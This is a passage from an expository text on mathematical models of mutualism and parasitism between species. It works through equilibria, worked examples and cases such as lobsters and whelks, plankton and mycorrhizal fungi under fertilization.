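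Because both single-species states are stable, neither species can invade the other from very small numbers. Suppose species 2 is at 30 and a few members of species 1 arrive. They gain nearly the full benefit of 0.6, but 30 consumers feed on very few suppliers, so the loss per head is about 0.2 × 30/0.3 = 20. The newcomers die out almost at once. Species 1 can increase from very small numbers only if species 2 is below about 1.2. Numerical solutions show that if species 2 is at 30, species 1 has to start at no less than about 14 to survive.

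In this model, two species can increase together when both are rare, because few consumers then feed on each supplier. Either species can also persist alone. A mutualism between two facultative species can therefore be easy to maintain but hard to start if one is already established.

The cause is an unusual effect of a species' own density. More members of species 1 crowd one another, which lowers growth, but they also share the loss to species 2. The slope of its per-capita growth rate with respect to its own density is

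0.2N₂/(0.3 + N₁)² − 0.01

With species 1 at 10, each additional member raises the growth rate of the others once species 2 exceeds about 5.3. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. It also accelerates any decline in species 1, because the loss per head increases as the population shrinks.

The size of the effect depends on e₁, which is only 0.3 in the example. When species 1 falls to 0.3, one hundredth of its density when alone, each consumer still takes half its maximum. That might be realistic for a consumer that lives on or inside its supplier. A consumer that has to search for scattered suppliers would probably take much less, and it might switch to other food.

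### Two nearly identical starts

The separatrices through the two saddle points divide the phase plane into three basins of attraction. The largest leads to coexistence, and each of the others leads to the loss of one species.

The table shows numerical solutions of the equations for two pairs of populations. The rates are per year. Species 2 starts at 20 in both pairs, and species 1 starts at 12 in one and 10 in the other.

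| Year | Species 1, from 12 | Species 2, from 20 | Species 1, from 10 | Species 2, from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 24 | 49 | 18 | 50 |
| 4 | 35 | 70 | 20 | 74 |
| 6 | 46 | 77 | 14 | 82 |
| 8 | 55 | 76 | 0 | 67 |
| Long run | 70 | 70 | 0 | 30 |

In the first case, species 2 grows faster than species 1, but there are always fewer than three partners per individual. Species 1 keeps growing. Species 2 overshoots to about 77, then declines slightly as the growing species 1 takes more from it. Both settle near 70.

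In the second case, the exchange also starts as a mutualism. The total effect is +0.20 on species 1 and +0.48 on species 2, and both populations grow quickly. After about two and a half years, species 2 passes the threshold of 3N₁ + 0.6, and from then on species 1 would grow faster without species 2. Species 1 still increases for another year, because the harm is smaller than its own capacity to grow. It peaks just below 20, then declines as fewer suppliers share a growing loss, and is extinct before the end of the eighth year.

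An ecologist who visited the second pair during the first two years would find two growing populations that benefit each other. The ecologist could not predict the coming collapse from the sign of the interaction or the direction of growth, although the starting densities had already determined it. Holland and DeAngelis also concluded in their 2009 paper that densities alone could determine the outcome of an interaction.

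Collapse can also begin immediately. If species 1 starts at 10 and species 2 at 60, species 1 gains 0.60 per head from the exchange and loses 1.17. It disappears in less than two years, while species 2 climbs to about 74 and then falls to 30. Hale and Valdovinos describe the same two routes to collapse, delayed and immediate, for the one-way version of the model. As a remedy, they suggest bringing the two densities closer together. In the delayed case above, adding two units of species 1 at the start would have been enough to prevent the collapse.

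### Why the exploiter ends up with fewer individuals

Overexploitation benefits species 2 at first. In the delayed collapse, species 2 peaks at about 84, well above the 70 it would reach under coexistence, because it still receives nearly the full benefit from species 1 as that population shrinks, while the few remaining members of species 1 take little from it.

But when species 1 disappears, species 2 loses the gain of 0.6, and its growth rate becomes 0.3 − 0.01N₂. At a density of 84 this is −0.54, so the population shrinks until it reaches 30. That is less than half the density it would have had if species 1 had survived. Holland and DeAngelis present it as a new prediction of their model that overexploitation can raise a species' density in the short term, but that both species reach higher densities in the long term without it.

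In the model, species 2 cannot evolve or learn to take less as its supplier becomes rare. Holland and DeAngelis leave open how overexploitation would affect the evolution of the two species.

### Who survives when the partners depend on each other

For an obligate species, Holland and DeAngelis lower r from 0.3 to zero and raise the ceiling of its benefit, a, from 0.6 to 0.9. The higher ceiling offsets the lower r, so all four combinations of facultative and obligate partners can coexist at about 70 each, but they differ in what happens after overexploitation.

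| Exploiting species | Exploited species | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facultative | Facultative | Exploiter survives alone at 30 |
| Facultative | Obligate | Exploiter survives alone at 30 |
| Obligate | Facultative | Both die out |
| Obligate | Obligate | Both die out |

The exploited species dies out in every row. The exploiter survives if it can live alone and otherwise dies out too. In a pair with one facultative and one obligate species, the outcome therefore depends on which becomes too numerous. If the obligate species does, it drives to extinction a partner that could have lived without it, then dies out itself. Holland and DeAngelis expect overexploitation by obligate consumers to be uncommon.

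These four cases do not isolate the effect of dependence, because the obligate species also has a higher benefit, which lets it tolerate about 4.5 partners per head instead of 3. If the benefit a had stayed at 0.6, two obligate species could still coexist, at 39.7 each, but barely. A small imbalance between them would shrink by about 0.6% a year, compared with about 30% a year for the facultative pair.

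Setting r to exactly zero also makes an obligate species unusually durable. On its own, it declines only through crowding, which weakens as the population shrinks. A population of 70 falls to about 9 after 10 years and is still near 1 after 100. Since deaths do not outnumber births at low density, two rare obligate partners can increase together from any small, balanced start. With r = −0.1, such a pair would die out from too little help if both started below about 0.05, as in the collapse described in the first section.

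The extinction of both species also depends on a rule outside the equations. When an obligate exploiter has reduced a facultative partner to almost nothing, the exploiter slowly declines for lack of food. After about 84 years its density drops below 1.2, and the partner's growth rate becomes positive again. The partner would then begin to recover in the equations, because densities there can become arbitrarily small without reaching zero. But its density by that time would be less than 10⁻⁸⁰, so no real population would have any members left. Holland and DeAngelis classify the empty habitat as unstable in all four combinations.

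A simulation therefore needs a density below which a population counts as extinct. In *A framework for predicting the dynamics of plant-mycorrhizal interactions*, Dulay, Soriano and Amarasekare set any biomass below 10⁻¹⁰ grams to zero in their model. The cut-off makes no difference when the exploiter is facultative, because the exploiter stays at 30 and still prevents its partner's return.

### What the collapse depends on

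An exchange of resources does not by itself lead to overexploitation. Revilla (2013), in *Numerical responses in resource-based mutualisms*, objects that Holland and DeAngelis let population densities stand in for resources without explaining how one leads to the other. Revilla's own model tracks the resource itself. If F is the amount of food that species 1 has supplied and species 2 has not yet eaten, then

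dF/dt = αN₁ − ωF − βFN₂

where α is the rate at which each supplier produces food, ω is the rate at which uneaten food decays, and β is the rate at which each consumer finds and eats it. Nectar and fruit usually last for a much shorter time than the plants and animals that exchange them. The amount of food therefore adjusts quickly to the two populations, and setting dF/dt to zero gives a good approximation:

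F = αN₁/(ω + βN₂)

In Revilla's model, each consumer converts the food it eats, βF, into growth. When there are more consumers, each gets a smaller share. The suppliers lose nothing further, because Revilla assumes that eating the food does not damage the organism that produced it, as when an organism secretes the food into its surroundings. With the same self-limitation as in the 2010 model, two facultative species have exactly one equilibrium at which they coexist. They reach it from any start at which both are present, and overexploitation never occurs.

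Extra consumers thus harm one another in Revilla's model, by competing for a limited supply, but harm the suppliers in the 2010 model. A plant with a fixed nectar cost is closer to Revilla's assumption, provided that visitors do not damage the flowers. A plant that loses seeds to its pollinator's larvae is closer to that of Holland and DeAngelis, who cite such seed-eaters in support of their equations. In their review, Hale and Valdovinos similarly distinguish models with fixed costs, which behave much like models with no costs, from models in which costs vary nonlinearly with consumption, which can produce overexploitation.

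The plant and fungus model of Dulay and colleagues agrees with Holland and DeAngelis. It includes the soil nutrient explicitly, but the loss to the plant has the same form as before. Per unit of plant biomass, the loss is mA/(P + H), where A is the biomass of the fungus, P is the biomass of the plant, m is the fungus's maximum consumption rate, and H is the plant biomass at which consumption reaches half its maximum. Dulay and colleagues find that, at equilibrium, a small increase in the fungus always lowers the plant's growth, even if the plant has more biomass than it would have without the fungus. The shared equilibrium of 69.8 has the same combination of harm from a small increase in the partner and benefit from the partner overall.

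Their model also differs from the 2010 model in who gains from better help. The fungus does not limit itself, so at equilibrium the plant has just enough biomass to replace the fungus's losses. If the fungus can provide the same help at a lower biomass, its own equilibrium biomass therefore rises, but the plant's does not. In the 2010 model, species 2 limits itself, and a higher benefit to species 1 increases the density of species 1.

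Holland and DeAngelis wanted a general theory, not a realistic account of any one pair of species, and they chose their functions because these were a simple extension of a well-understood predator model. They report similar results for a wide range of other values, but only where the consumption function exceeds the supply function. They do not expect any single choice of functions to suit all mutualisms, and they give fruit-eating animals as an example of a poor fit. In the model, enough of these animals can drive a plant population to extinction, which Holland and DeAngelis consider unlikely in nature.

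They ask for experiments that measure how consumption and supply vary with the density of each partner. This is demanding because the two equations contain 16 parameters. Only 12 quantities need to be estimated, since c appears only multiplied by a, and q only multiplied by b. Hale and Valdovinos warn that the work can still be overwhelming and suggest simpler versions in which benefits and costs are proportional to the feeding rate.

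For the plant and fungus model, Dulay and colleagues found published values for the fungus's maximum consumption rate, between 0.08 and 0.17 a day. They found none for H, which corresponds to e₁ and determines how steeply the loss per head rises as the supplier becomes rare. So they searched for values of H that allow both species to persist, and these spanned a 460-fold range, from 0.08 to 36.8 grams.

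## A model in which a resource is exchanged for a service

A bee takes nectar from a plant, but the plant takes no food from the bee. For such one-way exchanges, Holland and DeAngelis keep the loss term of the two-way model for the species that supplies the food and drop it for the species that eats the food and provides a service in return:

per-capita growth rate of the supplier = r₁ + c₁a₁₂N₂/(h₂ + N₂) − q₁b₁N₂/(e₁ + N₁) − d₁N₁

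per-capita growth rate of the consumer = r₂ + c₂a₂₁N₁/(h₁ + N₁) − d₂N₂

Species 1 is the supplier and species 2 the consumer. The supplier's equation has the same form as before, but its second term now stands for pollination, dispersal or defence, and c₁a₁₂ is the most that this service can add to the supplier's growth. The consumer gains from eating and loses only from crowding, so more suppliers never harm it. Only the consumer can overexploit its partner.

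### What the missing loss changes

With the same illustrative values as in the two-way example, each species again settles at 30 without the other. The consumer stops growing when

N₂ = 30 + 60N₁/(0.3 + N₁)

This is already 88 when there are only 10 suppliers, so the consumer settles close to 90 unless suppliers are very rare. Putting a value near 90 into the supplier's equation gives approximately

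0.898 − 17.9/(0.3 + N₁) − 0.01N₁ = 0

which has two solutions, near 29 and near 60. Solving both equations together gives five equilibria, one fewer than in the two-way model:

| Supplier | Consumer | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unstable |
| 30 | 0 | saddle point |
| 0 | 30 | stable |
| 60.1 | 89.7 | stable |
| 29.2 | 89.4 | saddle point |

Unlike the two-way model, this model has no second saddle point with both species present and no basin of attraction in which species 2 dies out. In the two-way model, a few members of species 2 that arrived among 30 of species 1 lost far more than they gained. Here they lose nothing to the suppliers and increase at a rate of about 0.89 a year, so a population of suppliers alone is no longer stable once any consumers arrive. A few suppliers still cannot invade a population of 30 consumers, because they share a very large loss.

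When the two species coexist, the supplier is twice as dense as it would be alone, and the consumer is three times as dense. The service adds 0.598 to the supplier's growth rate, and feeding the consumers subtracts 0.297. In the two-way model, both species settle at a density of 69.8. The consumer does better in this model because it supplies nothing, and the supplier does worse because it has more consumers to feed.

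Holland and DeAngelis note that a wider range of starting densities leads to coexistence than in the two-way model, because one of the two extinction basins has disappeared. In this example, however, the remaining basin is slightly larger than before. In numerical solutions with the consumer starting at 30, the supplier has to start at about 16 to survive, compared with about 14 in the two-way model.

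That difference can determine whether both species survive. In the two-way model, the pair that started at 12 and 20 survived. In the one-way model, starting with 12 suppliers and 20 consumers, the supplier climbs to about 27 in five years. By then the consumer has reached about 85, more than three consumers per supplier. The supplier then declines and dies out after about 12 years, and the consumer falls back to 30.

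As in the two-way model, an obligate consumer dies out after driving its supplier to extinction. But it can be less dangerous to the supplier than a facultative consumer, because it is less numerous. If r₂ is zero and the other values stay the same, the two species coexist at about 73.5 suppliers and 59.8 consumers, and the saddle point moves down to about 16 suppliers and 59 consumers.

Holland and DeAngelis classify this equilibrium as a spiral point, which means that the populations circle it as they approach. They describe the oscillations as very weak. With these values, one full circle would take about 400 years, while any deviation from equilibrium shrinks by about 44% a year, so an ecologist would see the populations settle without oscillating.

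### Smooth and sudden changes of outcome

The example so far has constant parameters and varies the starting densities. In *Transitions of interaction outcomes in a uni-directional consumer-resource system*, Wang and DeAngelis (2011) instead asked how the outcome depends on the parameters. They divided the parameter values into four regions, one for each outcome: mutualism, parasitism, commensalism (one species gains and the other is unaffected) and amensalism (one species loses and the other is unaffected). They showed that the outcome passes smoothly from one form to another as the parameters change continuously.

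*Oscillations in Age-Structured Models of Consumer-Resource Mutualisms* (Liu, Magal and Ruan, 2015) extends the model to consumers that need time to mature. The loss per supplier is βN₂, where β is the amount by which each mature consumer reduces a supplier's growth rate. Unlike the loss in the 2010 equations, it does not depend on how many suppliers there are.

Replacing the shared loss in the example above with βN₂, and changing nothing else, shows how smooth transitions can arise. The table classifies each outcome by comparing each species' equilibrium density with 30, its density when alone.

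| β | Supplier | Consumer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 72 | 90 | mutualism |
| 0.0067 | 30 | 89 | commensalism |
| 0.01 | 4 | 86 | parasitism |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 45 | parasitism |
| 0.03 | 0 | 30 | amensalism |

The supplier's density declines continuously from 72 to zero. In this illustration, commensalism occurs only at the one value of β where the benefit and the loss cancel. Amensalism means that the supplier has disappeared and the consumer has returned to the density it would have had without the supplier. By the same comparison, a collapse in the 2010 model also ends in amensalism when the consumer is facultative, although the consumer exploits its partner before that point.

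In the 2010 equations, the supplier collapses instead of declining gradually. If b₁, the most that each consumer can take, rises from 0.2 to about 0.227, the supplier's density falls from 60 to 45. The stable equilibrium then merges with the saddle point and both vanish, so the supplier falls to zero from 1.5 times the density it would reach alone. No stage of stable parasitism occurs before the collapse to serve as a warning. The difference arises because the loss is shared, which speeds up any decline in the supplier, as in the two-way model.

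A coexistence equilibrium in a model of mutualism can be parasitic. In a numerical example from Liu and colleagues, the supplier would reach a density of 8 alone but settles at 1 when the consumer is present. They call the interaction a mutualism because the consumer also provides a service, but it is parasitism if judged by comparing the supplier's equilibrium densities with and without the consumer. Their condition for a single coexistence equilibrium holds only when the supplier's density at that equilibrium is lower than it would be alone.

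### Oscillating outcomes without oscillating populations

Wang and DeAngelis also proved that their model has no periodic orbits, so the two populations cannot repeat the same cycle of densities forever. Liu and colleagues add that all the model's solutions settle at an equilibrium.

A standard argument shows that the illustration with βN₂ cannot cycle. On a phase plane with logarithmic scales, the area of any patch of starting points shrinks over time, because each species' per-capita growth rate falls as its own density rises. A repeating cycle would enclose a patch whose area stayed the same, so no such cycle can exist. The argument does not apply to the 2010 equations, where extra suppliers can raise one another's growth by sharing the loss.

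The abstract of the 2011 paper nevertheless mentions situations in which "periodic oscillations of the interaction outcomes emerge". It does not explain this phrase, which seems to contradict the proof. The two statements are compatible if the outcome is a label that depends on the parameters, and the parameters rise and fall. Suppose β in the illustration varies slowly between 0.005 and 0.008, perhaps because consumers do more damage in dry years. The supplier's equilibrium then moves between 45 and about 19, and the outcome alternates between mutualism and parasitism. The populations also oscillate, but only because outside conditions drive them. This is the most plausible reading, but it is an inference.

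The proof covers two species that respond to each other immediately. Liu and colleagues obtained lasting cycles when consumers took long enough to mature; the threshold in their example was about 12.6 units of time. In *Bifurcation and temporal periodic patterns in a plant–pollinator model*, Huang, Liu and Ruan (2017) also started from equations without cycles and produced cycles by adding a delay between pollinators' feeding and their population growth. In *Periodic oscillation and tri-stability in mutualism systems with two consumers*, Wang, Wu and DeAngelis (2021) found that adding a second consumer can also produce cycles.

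### Prey that kill young predators

In the models so far, the consumer has mixed effects on the resource species. The companion model in *Uni-directional consumer-resource theory characterizing transitions of interaction outcomes* (Wang, DeAngelis and Holland, 2011) reverses this, with the resource species both helping and harming the consumer and the consumer only harming the resource species. The paper's example is prey that can kill or eat their predator's eggs or larvae.

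Liu and colleagues mention several animals that eat or kill their own predators. Rock lobsters eat whelks around some South African islands, but elsewhere whelks can be so abundant that they overwhelm and eat the lobsters. Thrips can kill the small juveniles of the mites that prey on them. About 90 species of jellyfish and comb jellies eat the eggs or larvae of fish that feed on them when older. Liu and colleagues present these as examples for their own model, but the animals fit the companion model better, because in Liu and colleagues' model the resource only benefits the consumer.

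A curve from an earlier section illustrates the change of sign. Suppose that prey at density N add 0.6N/(0.3 + N) to the predator's growth rate as food and subtract 0.02N by killing the predator's young. The predator grows fastest at a prey density of 2.7. Above 29.7, it would grow faster without this prey. The predator still harms the prey, so the interaction has changed from predation to competition (minus/minus). It can't become mutualism because the prey doesn't benefit at any density.

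Wang and colleagues found six parameter regions, which correspond to predation or parasitism, amensalism and competition. As in the one-way model of mutualism, outcomes change smoothly with the parameters, and the model has no periodic solution. The outcome can also change with the starting densities.

Wang and colleagues use the model to explain Urabe and Sterner's 1996 experiments with algae and the small planktonic animals that eat them, reported in *Regulation of herbivore growth by the balance of light and nutrients*. The animals grew fastest at an intermediate balance of light and nutrients. When light was scarce relative to nutrients, more light produced more algae, and the animals grew faster. When light was already plentiful relative to nutrients, more light made the algae poorer food, and the animals grew more slowly.

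The experiments match the model's humped curve but not the mechanism of its main example, because the algae became less nutritious rather than killing young animals. The slower growth also shows only that the marginal effect of more light was negative. The total effect of the algae would be negative only if the animals did worse with algae than with no food. The experiments also varied light, which changed both the quantity and quality of the algae, so they do not isolate the effect of density.

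Later studies support the explanation based on food quality. In *Reduced light increases herbivore production due to stoichiometric effects of light/nutrient balance*, Urabe, Kyle and colleagues shaded water in a lake where phosphorus was scarce, and the production of plant-eating plankton rose. In *Effects of phosphorus enrichment on Daphnia–algae interactions in laboratory microcosms*, Frost, DaSilva and colleagues (2025) varied the phosphorus supply in containers of algae and *Daphnia*, or water fleas. In the low-phosphorus containers, the algae increased but the *Daphnia* did not. These algae were high in carbon relative to phosphorus, and the *Daphnia* produced few young.

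### Where the one-way form fits

Holland and DeAngelis list many one-way mutualisms. In most of their examples of dispersal, animals carry pollen or seeds and eat nectar, pollen, fruit or the fatty attachments on some seeds. Beetles also spread the spores of fungi whose tissue they eat. Their examples of defence include fungi that live inside plants, and ants that guard plants, caterpillars or sap-feeding insects in return for food.

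The supplier's loss term suits some of these cases better than others. With 30 consumers and a supplier density of 0.3, it lowers the supplier's growth rate by 10 a year, which would wipe out the population within months. A consumer that eats only nectar, fruit or seeds can at worst prevent all reproduction, after which the adult plants die off at their normal rate. The sudden collapse in the model is therefore unrealistic for long-lived plants unless the consumer also damages adult plants, as an insect that pollinates as an adult but eats leaves as a larva could. *Dynamical Transitions in a Pollination–Herbivory Interaction* (Revilla and Encinas–Viso, 2015) models such an insect with separate larval and adult stages.

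Some sap-feeding insects may lose very little, because the honeydew they supply to ants is a waste product. If b₁ is close to zero, consumers cannot overexploit them. Holland and DeAngelis classify a plant that feeds its ant guards as a one-way supplier, but they classify the exchange as two-way if the plant also takes up nitrogen from the ants' debris. Since the ants lose little by supplying debris, the consumer's loss term could still be negligible.

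Providing a service can harm the provider even when it supplies no food. Guarding ants, for example, lose foraging time. Holland and DeAngelis expect such losses to change how much the consumer eats, without requiring a new term. If guarding lowers the consumer's maximum gain, a₂₁, from 0.6 to 0.45 and the protection stays the same, the two species coexist at about 68 suppliers and 75 consumers, and the saddle point moves to about 21 suppliers and 74 consumers. The consumer's loss makes the supplier safer because there are fewer consumers to feed, so a model that ignores this loss overstates the danger to the supplier.

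The model may also understate the danger to the consumer. It assumes that providing the service only reduces how much the consumer eats, so the consumer's gain can fall to zero but not below, and the supplier can't become a parasite. But providing the service could also injure or kill the consumer, for example if a few ants have to defend many caterpillars against dangerous enemies. The loss per ant would then rise with the number of caterpillars per ant. If this loss took the same form as in the two-way model, the second extinction basin could return, and the caterpillars could drive the ants to extinction.

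## How costs, supplies and outside conditions move the point of change

A partner can become harmful when its population grows past the density at which costs exceed benefits. It can also become harmful at the same density if its help becomes less valuable or more costly, which lowers that threshold. The equations represent population growth as a change in density, and a drought, a new predator or added fertilizer as a change in parameters.

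In their 2009 paper, Holland and DeAngelis found that changes in parameters produced all six pairs of signs, and that densities alone could determine whether the outcome was coexistence or extinction. In the two-way model of the previous sections, the partner of a species at a density of 30 becomes harmful when the partner's own density exceeds 90.6. Halving the maximum benefit lowers that threshold to about 45.

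Whether the change can be reversed by altering density depends on its cause. If a partner is harmful only because it is too numerous, reducing its population restores the benefit. But if its help is no longer useful, it may not be beneficial at any density. For example, the ants that protected treehoppers in Arizona made no detectable difference in the year when predators were rare, and changing the number of ants would probably not have helped.

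The parameters can depend on the partners themselves as well as on soil and weather. *Functioning of mycorrhizal associations along the mutualism-parasitism continuum* lists the environment, the stage of development and possibly the partners' genotypes as causes of parasitism in root fungi.

### Gradual causes and abrupt changes

Hernandez introduced the interaction coefficient that changes sign with the partner's density in 1998. An earlier section used its simplest version, the straight line b − cN. For their detailed analysis, Hernandez and Barradas chose a function in which the effect of each partner levels off at high density:

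α₁ = (b₁N₂ − N₂²)/(1 + c₁N₂²)

per-capita growth rate of species 1 = (r₁/K₁)(K₁ − N₁ + α₁N₂)

Here α₁ is the effect of each unit of partner density, and K₁ is the density that species 1 reaches alone. The equation for species 2 has the same form.

The effect changes sign when N₂ equals b₁, so b₁ is the point of change. For aphids that ants protect, b₁ would rise if predators became more common, because the aphids could then benefit from a larger number of ants. A higher c₁ makes species 1 less sensitive to its partner but does not move the point of change. K₁, which measures how good the environment is for species 1 on its own, does not move that point either but affects how numerous both species become.

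Solving the equations with one of Hernandez and Barradas's sets of values (b₁ = 2, b₂ = 5, c₁ = c₂ = 0.5 and K₂ = 1) shows what happens as the environment improves for species 1. Each pair of numbers gives the densities of species 1 and species 2 at a stable equilibrium.

| K₁ | Stable equilibrium | Other stable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 and 1.87 | none |
| 3 | 0.87 and 3.26 | none |
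| 5 | 1.18 and 4.13 | 5.29 and 0.46 |
| 7 | 1.68 and 4.88 | 7 and 0 |
| 8 | 8 and 0 | none |

In the poorest environment, both species reach higher densities than they would alone, so the interaction is mutualistic. When K₁ is 3, species 1 is a victim, because it settles at a density of 0.87 but would reach 3 alone.

When K₁ is 5, either species can be common and exploit the other. If species 1 is the exploiter, species 2 settles at 0.46 instead of 1. The parameters are the same in both cases, so only the starting densities determine which species is the exploiter.

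If K₁ continues to rise, species 1 recovers slowly at first, to a density of about 2.3. The equilibrium in which species 1 is the victim then disappears at K₁ = 7.7. Species 1 jumps to 7.7, and species 2 falls from about 4.9 to zero.

Lowering K₁ slightly does not undo this. A few members of species 2 can increase again only when K₁ is below about 5.5, and even then species 1 remains more common. The original state, with species 2 dominant, returns only when K₁ falls below about 4.2. Between 4.2 and 7.7, the outcome therefore depends on the history of the two populations, which ecologists call hysteresis.

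Hernandez and Barradas conclude that poor environments favour coexistence and good ones favour the loss of one partner, because a species that does well alone becomes so common that it harms the other. This conclusion applies to facultative partners whose effects on each other both turn negative at high density.

The sign of the interaction can also change while both densities stay the same. Suppose b₁ rises from 2 to 4.5 because predators have become more common, and K₁ falls from 5 to about 0.53 because food has become scarce. Densities of 1.18 and 4.13 are a stable equilibrium both before and after these changes, so a census of the two species would show no difference. Species 1 is a victim before the changes, because it would reach a density of 5 alone, but a beneficiary afterwards, because it would then reach only about 0.53 alone.

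### Lobsters, whelks and migrants

Hernandez and Barradas apply their model to two islands 4 km apart off South Africa. Around Malgas Island, rock lobsters are abundant and eat whelks. Around Marcus Island, lobsters are absent and whelks are very common. When Barkai and McQuaid moved a thousand lobsters to Marcus Island, the whelks ate them all within a week.

When K₁ is 7 in the table, the model has a state that resembles each island, one with few whelks (species 1) and many lobsters, and the other with many whelks and no lobsters. A disturbance had removed the lobsters from Marcus Island, and in the model such a loss is enough to move the populations from one state to the other. This explanation fits the similar physical conditions on the two islands.

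Hernandez and Barradas also suggest that the disturbance might have raised K₁, because whelks do better without lobsters. That seems inconsistent with their definition of K₁ as the density whelks reach when there are no lobsters, since removing lobsters cannot raise that density. Something else would have had to improve, such as the whelks' food supply. They describe their reading of the case as speculative, and two islands are too few to confirm it or rule it out.

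Migration can also change the interaction. In Hernandez's two-habitat model, species 2 exploits species 1 in one habitat when there is no migration. When members of species 2 leave for the other habitat at a rate of 0.5, the interaction in the first habitat becomes mutualistic. Their departure lowers the density of species 2 there only slightly, but enough for species 1 to exceed the density it would reach alone. In the habitat that receives the migrants, species 2 exceeds the density it could sustain without them.

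Emigration has kept the exploiter's density down in the first habitat, but the benefit and cost curves are the same as before. An ecologist who studied only that habitat might look for a change in costs or benefits and find none.

### Zhang's parabola

Zhang's 2003 model makes the growth of each species a parabolic function of the other's density. Such a parabola can be written as

per-capita growth rate of species 1 = k − N₁ − a(N₂ − p)²

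Growth is fastest when the partner's density is p. Multiplying out the square gives

(k − ap²) − N₁ + 2apN₂ − aN₂²

This equation has the same form as Hernandez's with a straight-line coefficient. With k = 5.8125, a = 0.2 and p = 3.75, it becomes 3 − N₁ + 1.5N₂ − 0.2N₂², the worked example from the section on benefit and cost curves. The two formulas can describe the same populations, but they respond differently when a single parameter changes. In the parabola, the density that species 1 reaches alone is k − ap². Raising p from 3.75 to 4.5 increases the most helpful number of partners but lowers the density of species 1 alone from 3 to about 1.8. The partner then looks more valuable partly because species 1 does worse without it. In Hernandez's form, K₁ stays the same unless it is changed separately.

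Zhang's main contribution is to apply the curve to two competitors that help each other when rare and compete when common. Rodriguez Messan, Kopp and colleagues, in *Dynamical implications of bi-directional resource exchange within a meta-ecosystem*, review this model and two later ones like it. They report that species that would exclude each other under pure competition can coexist if they help each other at low density. A strong competitor, or one that starts out common, can also reach a higher density than it would alone.

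A model in which two species harm each other when common is plausible for competitors for the same resources. It suits a host and its symbiont less well, because a larger host population does not usually harm the symbiont. Neuhauser and Fargione (2004) raise this objection in *A mutualism–parasitism continuum model and its application to plant–mycorrhizae interactions* and start instead from predator–prey equations.

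### A fungus that loses its value

In Neuhauser and Fargione's model, the fungus feeds on the plant but also raises the plant biomass that the soil can support. If P is the biomass of the plant and A that of the fungus, then

per-capita growth rate of the plant = r[1 − P/(K + gA)] − aA

per-capita growth rate of the fungus = bP − d(1 + eA)

The fungus needs the plant, but the plant can live alone at a biomass of K, which represents soil fertility. Each unit of fungus raises the plant's carrying capacity by g and lowers its growth rate by a. The number b converts plant biomass into fungal growth, d is the fungus's death rate when it is rare, and e sets how much crowding adds to that rate.

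Neuhauser and Fargione use r = 2, g = 5, a = 0.3, b = 3 and d = e = 1. The table shows equilibria for increasingly fertile soil. The benefit is how much the higher ceiling raises the plant's growth rate at its present biomass, and the cost is aA. Each figure is rounded separately.

| Plant alone (K) | Plant with fungus | Benefit | Cost | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.39 | 4.63 | 1.85 | +2.78 |
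| 2 | 2.39 | 2.25 | 1.85 | +0.39 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 1.46 | 1.86 | −0.40 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.83 | 1.87 | −1.04 |
| 10 | 2.43 | 0.37 | 1.88 | −1.51 |

As soil gets richer, the cost to the plant hardly changes, because poor soil has almost as much fungus as rich soil, but the benefit falls by more than nine tenths. Poor soil could not support a plant biomass anywhere near 2.4 without the fungus, whereas rich soil could support well over that. The fungus raises the plant's biomass by a fifth when K is 2 and lowers it by a fifth when K is 3.

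At the point of change, the plant has the same biomass with and without the fungus, so P = K. Substituting this into the plant's equation gives K + gA = gr/a, which is 33.3 here. The fungus's equation gives A = 3K − 1. Solving these two equations gives K = 2.4.

In the same calculation, halving the cost a moves the point of change from 2.4 to 4.5, but doubling the benefit g moves it only to 2.5. Even an unlimited g could not move it beyond 2.6, because once the fungus has raised the ceiling far above the plant's actual biomass, raising it further does little for growth. The small effect of g depends on the assumption that the fungus helps by raising a ceiling. If the fungus increased the plant's growth rate directly, a larger benefit could matter much more.

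Neuhauser and Fargione also apply the marginal test at equilibrium. They show that the shift to parasitism always occurs in poorer soil by this test than by the comparison of long-run biomass. In the example, when K is 2, additional fungus already slows the plant's growth, although the plant has more biomass than it would alone.

The model leaves out much of what happens in roots. It treats soil fertility as a single number, and it doesn't let the plant give the fungus less when the plant needs less help. Neuhauser and Fargione acknowledge that a plant able to do this might keep the interaction mutualistic in richer soil. *The continuum concept remains a useful framework for studying mycorrhizal functioning* argues that carbon costs and phosphorus benefits alone are not enough to predict how these fungi affect plants. The model therefore explains how fertilizer could make a fungus harmful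 but does not predict how much fertilizer it would take.

### When fertilizer favours a cheater

Fertilizer can also change which fungus the plant has. Neuhauser and Fargione add a second fungus, a cheater, which takes carbon but gives nothing back and competes with the helpful fungus for the same plants. They assume the helpful fungus grows faster on a given amount of plant biomass, perhaps because plants reward it.

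Fast growth matters most when plants are scarce, while competition between the fungi matters more when plants are abundant. In one example, the helpful fungus keeps the cheater out when K is 2, but when K is 3, the cheater can invade and persist at a low biomass of 0.03. In another example, where K is 20 and the cheater competes more strongly, the cheater eventually eliminates the helpful fungus.

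The example with the stronger competitor also shows how the effects of densities differ from those of parameters. When K is 2, a few cheaters cannot invade a plant population with plenty of helpful fungus. But if cheaters are common at the start, they persist at a biomass of about 2.7, and the helpful fungus falls from 6.2 to 1.2. Both states are stable in the same soil. When K is 20, the cheater wins even if it starts out rare.

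The label "cheater" can be misleading here. When K is 20, the plant has a biomass of 2.67 with the cheater alone and 2.45 with the helpful fungus alone. Each unit of cheater takes more from the plant, but there are only 4.3 units of it, compared with 6.4 of the helpful fungus. Both fungi are severe parasites in soil this rich, since the plant would reach 20 without them.

The result also depends on the assumption that the helpful fungus grows faster. If helping the plant slows a fungus's growth, so that the cheater grows faster, fertilizer favours the helpful fungus instead. Neuhauser and Fargione regard the relationship between growth and helpfulness as an open question. They infer that helpful fungi must grow faster because field studies associate fertile soil with less beneficial fungi. This part of the model is therefore based on the field pattern and can't be tested against it.

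Rodriguez Messan and colleagues extend the equations to two neighbouring ecosystems that supply each other, such as a stream and its banks. Insects that emerge from the water feed spiders and birds on land, and insects that fall into the water feed fish. Each ecosystem raises the ceiling on the other's production but also causes it losses. An ecosystem is certain to persist if its own growth rate exceeds its loss rate per unit of neighbour multiplied by the production its neighbour would reach alone. With a growth rate of 2 and a loss rate of 0.3, it is certain to persist if its neighbour would reach less than about 6.7 alone. Enriching only one ecosystem can therefore remove the other's guarantee of survival.

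### Following the resource itself

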